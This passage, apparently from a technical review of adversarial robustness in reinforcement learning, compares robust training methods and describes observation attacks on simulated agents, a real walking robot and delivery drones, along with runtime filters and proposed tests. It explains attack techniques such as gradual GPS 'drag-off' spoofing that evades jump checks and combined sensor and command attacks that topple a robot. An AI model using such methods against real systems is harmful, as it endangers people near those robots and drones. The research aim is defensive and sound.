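2. The program tries 40 sizes and finds the largest that leaves the required share of the return.
3. It draws the actual size at random, usually below this limit but occasionally above it, so that the critic also learns about stronger attacks.

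The researchers tested this on HalfCheetah by retraining an existing SAC agent for 30 million steps. The best agents, with α = 0.6, also had a higher natural return than agents trained at fixed or random attack strengths. The evidence covers only one robot, three training runs and gradient attacks, with no learned attackers.

The method can also avoid the loss in ordinary performance that caution causes, by not teaching the agent to be cautious. If the unrestricted attacker is strong enough to make every action equally bad, the reward-preserving attack leaves the actions ranked as they would be without an attack. The agent can learn to recover from false observations, but it has no reason to prefer the safer route.

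### Unavoidable losses and training losses

Let $N^*$ be the highest possible natural return, and let N(d) be the highest natural return of any policy that earns at least d under the optimal attacker. Andam and colleagues describe robust training in similar terms, as maximizing natural return while keeping the return under attack above a floor. If a trained agent has a natural return of N and earns d under the optimal attacker, its total cost splits into two parts:

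$$N^*-N=\underbrace{N^*-N(d)}_{\text{unavoidable}}+\underbrace{N(d)-N}_{\text{due to training}}$$

In the ledge example, suppose training produces a robot that creeps along the long route, earning 75 without an attack and 70 under one. It has lost 25 points of ordinary performance. Safety requires giving up 10 of those points, but better training could recover the other 15.

For robots, nobody knows N(d), but a better agent puts a lower limit on it. ARPO's losses appear to come almost entirely from training. On Ant, SA-PPO had a natural return of 5,367 in the December 2025 tests, almost the same as ordinary PPO's, and its lowest return under attack was 2,355, well above ARPO's 1,648. On the other three tasks, BARPO also beat ARPO under attack while keeping at least 95 percent of ordinary PPO's natural return. The conclusion about ARPO's losses could change if stronger attackers defeated these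 agents.

ARPO's own results on Hopper support the same conclusion. The critic attack raised its return from 2,101 to 3,156, and a need for caution would not explain why the same network performed much better when its observations were slightly wrong.

About three quarters of SA-PPO's 3,485-point loss on HalfCheetah also looks avoidable, because PA-ATLA had a natural return of 6,289 in the 2022 tests and was more robust than SA-PPO. But PA-ATLA had memory, so this does not show that a memoryless agent could have done as well.

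Ahmed suggests that a policy should first learn its task on clean observations, because it can then become smoother without losing its ability to do the task.

A direct test would run ARPO twice, once from a random policy and once from a trained agent with high natural return and good robustness, such as BARPO's. Both runs would use the same network, attack budget and number of further steps, and researchers would test the resulting policies against the same large set of attackers. If the second run kept its high natural return and was at least as robust as the first, the first had become stuck. If the second run lost natural return and became more robust, greater robustness would require giving up some natural return, at least among policies within reach of that starting policy.

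Researchers could test this more exactly on a small problem, such as a grid with few states, where they could compute N(d) for every d and measure how far each trained agent falls below it. Repeating the calculation for agents with memory would show how much of the unavoidable loss in performance comes from having to act on a single observation.

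## Whether bounded observation attacks matter for deployed systems

Giving up natural return for robustness makes sense only if the agent will face something like the attacks it trained against. Most of the evidence on this question comes from simulators, but one research group has attacked a real walking robot.

### Reasons to prepare for the worst case

Sensors can be badly wrong even without an attack. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) cites GPS errors of 10 to 60 meters among tall buildings, where satellite signals bounce off walls. It also cites field demonstrations in which GPS spoofing, the broadcasting of fake satellite signals, succeeded 5 to 40 percent of the time. Those demonstrations targeted drone navigation, not policies trained by reinforcement learning, but a learned policy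 that relies on GPS would receive the same false positions.

An agent that withstands the optimal attacker also withstands any sensor error that stays within B(s), whether random, constant or slowly drifting, so engineers would only need to know how large the error can get.

Learned attacks can also find weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pushed a simulated four-legged robot with forces of up to 100 newtons. Four standard push tests never made it fall in 1,000 trials, but a learned attacker with the same force limit succeeded every time. The researchers then gave 100 volunteers with robotics backgrounds five minutes each to topple the robot by pushing it and changing its steering commands, and only three succeeded. These attacks did not involve false observations.

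### Reasons to doubt the standard attack

According to *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023), the standard attacker needs access to the agent's perception system, knowledge of its network and training, and the ability to alter observations in real time. Someone with that much control over a robot might find it easier to send false commands to its motors.

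Real attacks can also be gradual. Zongo and colleagues describe a "drag-off" attack, in which the spoofer matches the real GPS signal, captures the receiver and then slowly moves the reported position away from the true one. If the reported position jumped by 60 meters in one second, a simple check could reject the reading, because the drones in their study can fly at no more than 36 meters per second. A drift of 1 meter per second would reach the same error in a minute and look normal. The optimal standard attacker could also choose this drift, but an agent trained against a weaker attacker may never have encountered it.

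A further problem is that a budget on normalized simulator states has no fixed physical meaning. On Hopper, the usual budget is 0.075 standard deviations per coordinate. An episode ends when the torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians, so the standard deviation of the tilt can be at most about 0.2 radians. The attacker can therefore change the tilt reading by no more than about:

$$0.075\times 0.2\ \text{rad}=0.015\ \text{rad}\approx 0.9^\circ$$

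If the tilts were spread evenly over the allowed range, the limit would be 0.5°. Shi and colleagues measured peak orientation errors of almost 3° on a real four-legged robot walking across a flat indoor floor. The robots differ, but the standard budget seems to allow less tilt error than a working robot already has. It also lets the attacker falsify the joint angles, which modern encoders measure with negligible error. A budget that treats all coordinates alike can thus be too small for one sensor and too large for another.

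### An attack on a real walking robot

Shi and colleagues tested ANYmal, a four-legged robot, with a controller that had been used on a mission in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition. In simulation, they used PPO to train an attacker that could falsify the robot's roll, pitch and yaw by up to 3° each and change its velocity commands by up to 0.5 meters per second. Each alteration could change by at most a tenth of its limit every 0.02 seconds, so a complete reversal took at least 0.4 seconds.

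The attack made the robot lose its balance on flat ground, both in simulation and on the hardware, where the researchers stopped the test early to prevent damage. When they limited the orientation error to 2°, the attack failed in both settings. The matching results are good evidence that the weakness was not just a flaw in the simulator.

However, false orientation readings failed as an attack on their own, as did attacks on commands alone and forces of up to 15 newtons on the robot's feet alone. Every combination of two attacks succeeded. The experiment therefore does not show that an observation attack of this size threatens the robot by itself. Shi and colleagues consider the risk of such failures in normal operation "non-negligible", but they did not measure how often ordinary sensor errors and commands would combine to cause them.

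The attacker's goal also affected whether the robot fell. An attacker that minimized the agent's return, as in the SA-MDP, made the robot walk badly but did not make it fall, because a fall yields zero reward while bad walking keeps incurring penalties. Rewarding the attacker for falls, tilting, shaking and excessive torque did make the robot fall. A low return is therefore not always a good measure of danger.

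They then continued training the controller in simulation, with a 5 percent chance of facing the attacker instead of random disturbances. New attackers could not topple the retrained robot in simulation or on hardware, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. Its average error in following velocity commands changed by less than 0.01 meters per second on four kinds of terrain. Retraining had ruined the PPO agents in the 2020 tests, where attacks affected half of the training steps. Attacking less often and starting with an already competent controller probably helped the robot.

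Controllers without neural networks can also have this weakness. In simulation, a similar attack toppled a robot that used model predictive control, a conventional method that plans movements with an explicit physical model.

### Drones that share false positions

Zongo and colleagues studied delivery drones in a traffic simulator, without hardware. Each drone follows a fixed route and decides every second whether to slow down, keep its speed or speed up. It relies on its own GPS position and those broadcast by nearby drones, so bad GPS can distort where it places both itself and the surrounding traffic. The budgets κ have physical units: 60 meters for each position coordinate, 2 meters per second for speed and 5° for heading.

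With probability R at each step, the attack replaces the true state s with:

$$\hat s=s-\kappa\odot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s V(s)\big)$$

The symbol ⊙ means that each coordinate has its own budget. The attack is a single FGSM step that lowers the critic's estimate V. The robust policy started as an ordinary policy and continued training under this attack. This training used a smoothness penalty and another penalty that kept the policy close to the original on true observations.

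The ordinary policy avoided nearly all near-collisions, in which two drones come within 100 meters of each other, until R reached about 0.25, and the robust policy did so until about 0.35. At R = 0.95, the ordinary policy had about 18 near-collisions per episode and the robust one about 5. Without an attack, the two were similarly safe. Both penalties were necessary, since the smoothness penalty alone caused many near-collisions even without an attack.

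Like the critic attack on PPO, this attack selects observations with low critic values, which may not lead to harmful actions. It also occurs at independent random times, unlike a drag-off attack. Zongo and colleagues expect the robust policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent.

### Correcting observations during operation

A filter can protect a policy without retraining it. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, tested two filters on a policy trained with accurate positions. Both filters start from the most dangerous traffic situation that fits the readings. They find it by moving the drones in each pair toward each other by the largest assumed error.

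The action filter predicts the situation one second ahead and overrides the policy if the safety margin would shrink too fast. The observation filter instead shows the policy the dangerous situation and lets it choose the action. The observation filter resembles the worst-case rule for agents with a belief, except that it doesn't use past observations to rule anything out.

The table gives near-collisions per episode, averaged over 100 simulated episodes. At a GPS error level of 1, positions can be wrong by the full 60 meters.

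| GPS error level | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

The action filter made almost no difference. Zongo and Wei argue that its one-second rule interrupts maneuvers the policy has learned to carry out over many seconds. The observation filter leaves those maneuvers intact, but it may make the drones too cautious when GPS works well. Without GPS errors, near-collisions rose from two to eight in 100 episodes, a difference small enough that it could be chance. The filter also assumes that headings are correct, so an attacker could falsify them to make a head-on approach look like a crossing.

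The results of the two drone studies depend heavily on the kind of error. Without a filter, the policy in the later study had 0.67 near-collisions per episode at the highest error level, while the ordinary policy in the earlier study had about 18 at R = 0.95. The later attack makes drones seem farther apart than they are, while the earlier one lowers the critic's estimate and can also falsify headings. Neither study trained an attacker to cause collisions, so the worst case may be worse than either figure.

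Two other filters hurt the SAC highway agent tested by Mohan and colleagues even more than smoothing did. Clipping unusual observations cut its score to about 31 percent of normal, and replacing suspicious ones cut it to about 16 percent.

### Ordinary changes to images

Cameras move, lenses blur and lighting changes. Korkmaz tested how such changes affect Atari agents by applying the same alteration to every frame, without using any knowledge of the agent. The table gives the share of its score that each agent lost in BankHeist, where 1 means all of it. SA-DDQN is a version of SA-DQN based on double DQN.

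| Change to each frame | Ordinary agent | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by one pixel in each direction | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rotation by 1.4° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Blur over 5 × 5 pixels | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Higher brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Shifts and rotations ruined the performance of all three agents, while blur did almost no harm to SA-DDQN's. These results do not show that robust training makes agents more fragile.

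Korkmaz bases that conclusion on a second experiment, which varied the strength of changes in brightness, contrast, rotation and image compression. Over a wide range of strengths, the adversarially trained agents did worse than ordinary ones. For example, brightening every pixel by 3.1 to 20 gray levels made an adversarially trained agent fail almost completely but had a negligible effect on an ordinary one. Korkmaz's explanation is that adversarial perturbations mostly add fine detail, while brightness affects the image as a whole. Training against changes in fine detail may leave an agent more sensitive to changes that affect the whole image.

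Brightening a frame by three gray levels exceeds the usual training budget of one. This is a serious problem for the claim that adversarially trained agents are robust in general, but it does not contradict their results within the ε-ball. The obvious next step is to compare them with agents trained on randomly shifted and brightened frames.

Sun and colleagues reply that such transformations rarely change what matters for the task and that diffusion-based defenses can remove them. In Freeway, their DP-DQN agent scored 27.2 when every frame was rotated by 1° and 26.8 when it was shifted by one pixel, compared with about 30 under a standard PGD attack. These results support using a denoiser, but they do not address Korkmaz's criticism of robustly trained agents that have no denoiser.

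### False images that change the scene

Sun and colleagues consider attacks that change the meaning of a scene more dangerous than bounded ones. In a camera image from the driving simulator AirSim, a PGD attack with a budget of 15/255 added visible noise but left the pedestrians in place. Their SHIFT-O attack removed the pedestrians, and their SHIFT-I attack made it look as if the car had already passed the crosswalk.

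The table gives average scores over ten simulated runs in AirSim. An ordinary DQN scored 40.3 without an attack.

| Agent | SHIFT-O, every frame | SHIFT-O, a quarter of frames | SHIFT-I, every frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 9.8 | 20.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | 5.4 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | 5.2 | 20.7 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | 0.9 | 20.7 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | 18.8 | 17.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | 20.8 | 22.8 | 6.2 |

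Robust training against small perturbations did not visibly protect agents here. SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN all scored below the ordinary agent when SHIFT-O altered every frame, although their lower scores without an attack could explain part of the gap. The two agents with denoisers did better under SHIFT-O but not under SHIFT-I.

Sun and colleagues say that their attack breaks all known defenses, but some defenses held up when the attack altered only a quarter of the frames. In Freeway, DMBP still scored 31.0 under SHIFT-O, compared with 34.1 for an unattacked DQN.

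These attacks need more access than the standard one, because the attacker must see the true images and replace them with generated ones in real time. If a false image removes every trace of a pedestrian, a policy that receives only that image cannot detect the pedestrian, so a second sensor could help more than further training. Sun and colleagues say that even a single true image could expose SHIFT-I, because its imaginary scene drifts so far from the real one.

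### Agents that learn a model of the world

Some agents learn a world model, which predicts how a situation will develop, and train their policy on sequences the model generates. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four such agents, all related to the Dreamer agent, on 20 simulated tasks, including walking, balancing a pole and moving objects with a robot arm.

A Dreamer agent turns each image into an internal state that also carries information from earlier images. Its policy, critic and predictions all use this state. Zhang, Tan and colleagues compared five goals for FGSM and PGD attacks on the image. The last column shows for how many of the 80 agent and task pairs each goal was the most damaging.

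| Goal of the attack | Times most damaging |
|---|---|
| Lower the critic's value estimate | 32 |
| Make the policy's actions more random | 28 |
| Change the policy's action distribution | 12 |
| Move the internal state away from its normal value | 4 |
| Make the internal state disagree with the model's prediction | 4 |

The table ranks attack goals but does not show which component fails, or that the critic is the weakest one. Dreamer uses its critic to train the policy, and after training the policy alone chooses actions. A false image that lowers the critic's estimate can then do harm only by also changing the internal state that the policy uses.

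In the timing tests, attacking the first half of an episode did more harm than attacking the second half. Zhang, Tan and colleagues suggest that early false images contaminate the agent's memory. But a robot that falls early also has to recover physically, so memory may not be the cause. Attacks on every second frame still did substantial harm, while attacks on every fourth or sixth frame did little more harm than random noise.

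Researchers could find the component that fails by running the agent on attacked images and restoring one component at a time to the value it would have on the true images. If restoring the memory recovered most of the lost return, the memory would be the main problem. If only restoring the encoding of the current image recovered the return, the weakness would be in that encoding.

The benchmark gives some support to the concern about attackers without access to the agent's network. In one arm-reaching task, perturbations computed on one agent also considerably reduced the performance of the other three. Simple image filters, JPEG compression and median filtering, recovered some of the lost performance, but less when the attacker accounted for the filter. In the pole-balancing task, filtering may also have blurred the thin pole that the agent needed to see.

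### Tests that could decide the matter

Researchers first need to know whether real sensor errors fit inside the perturbation sets they use. They could operate robots and drones alongside an accurate reference, such as motion capture, and record each sensor's error in physical units. The recordings should include poor weather, damaged sensors and staged spoofing attacks. This data would show how large the errors get, how long they last and which sensors fail together.

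Researchers could then make a direct comparison by training one policy on random noise, another on recorded errors and a third against a bounded attacker, with the same computing time for each. They would test all three on hardware with new recorded errors and new staged attacks, with and without a runtime filter. If the policy trained against the attacker failed less often than the one trained on recorded errors, without losing much ordinary performance, bounded attacks would be useful for training deployed systems. If the policy trained on recorded errors did just as well, bounded attacks would mainly be useful for finding weaknesses before deployment. Researchers would need about 200 runs per policy to distinguish reliably between failure rates of 2 and 8 percent.

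Accident records could provide further evidence. Investigators could replay the sensor data from a failure in a simulator, correct the false readings and see whether the policy would have acted safely. If small errors turned out to cause many real failures, that would be a much stronger reason to defend against them than any result on Hopper or Pong.
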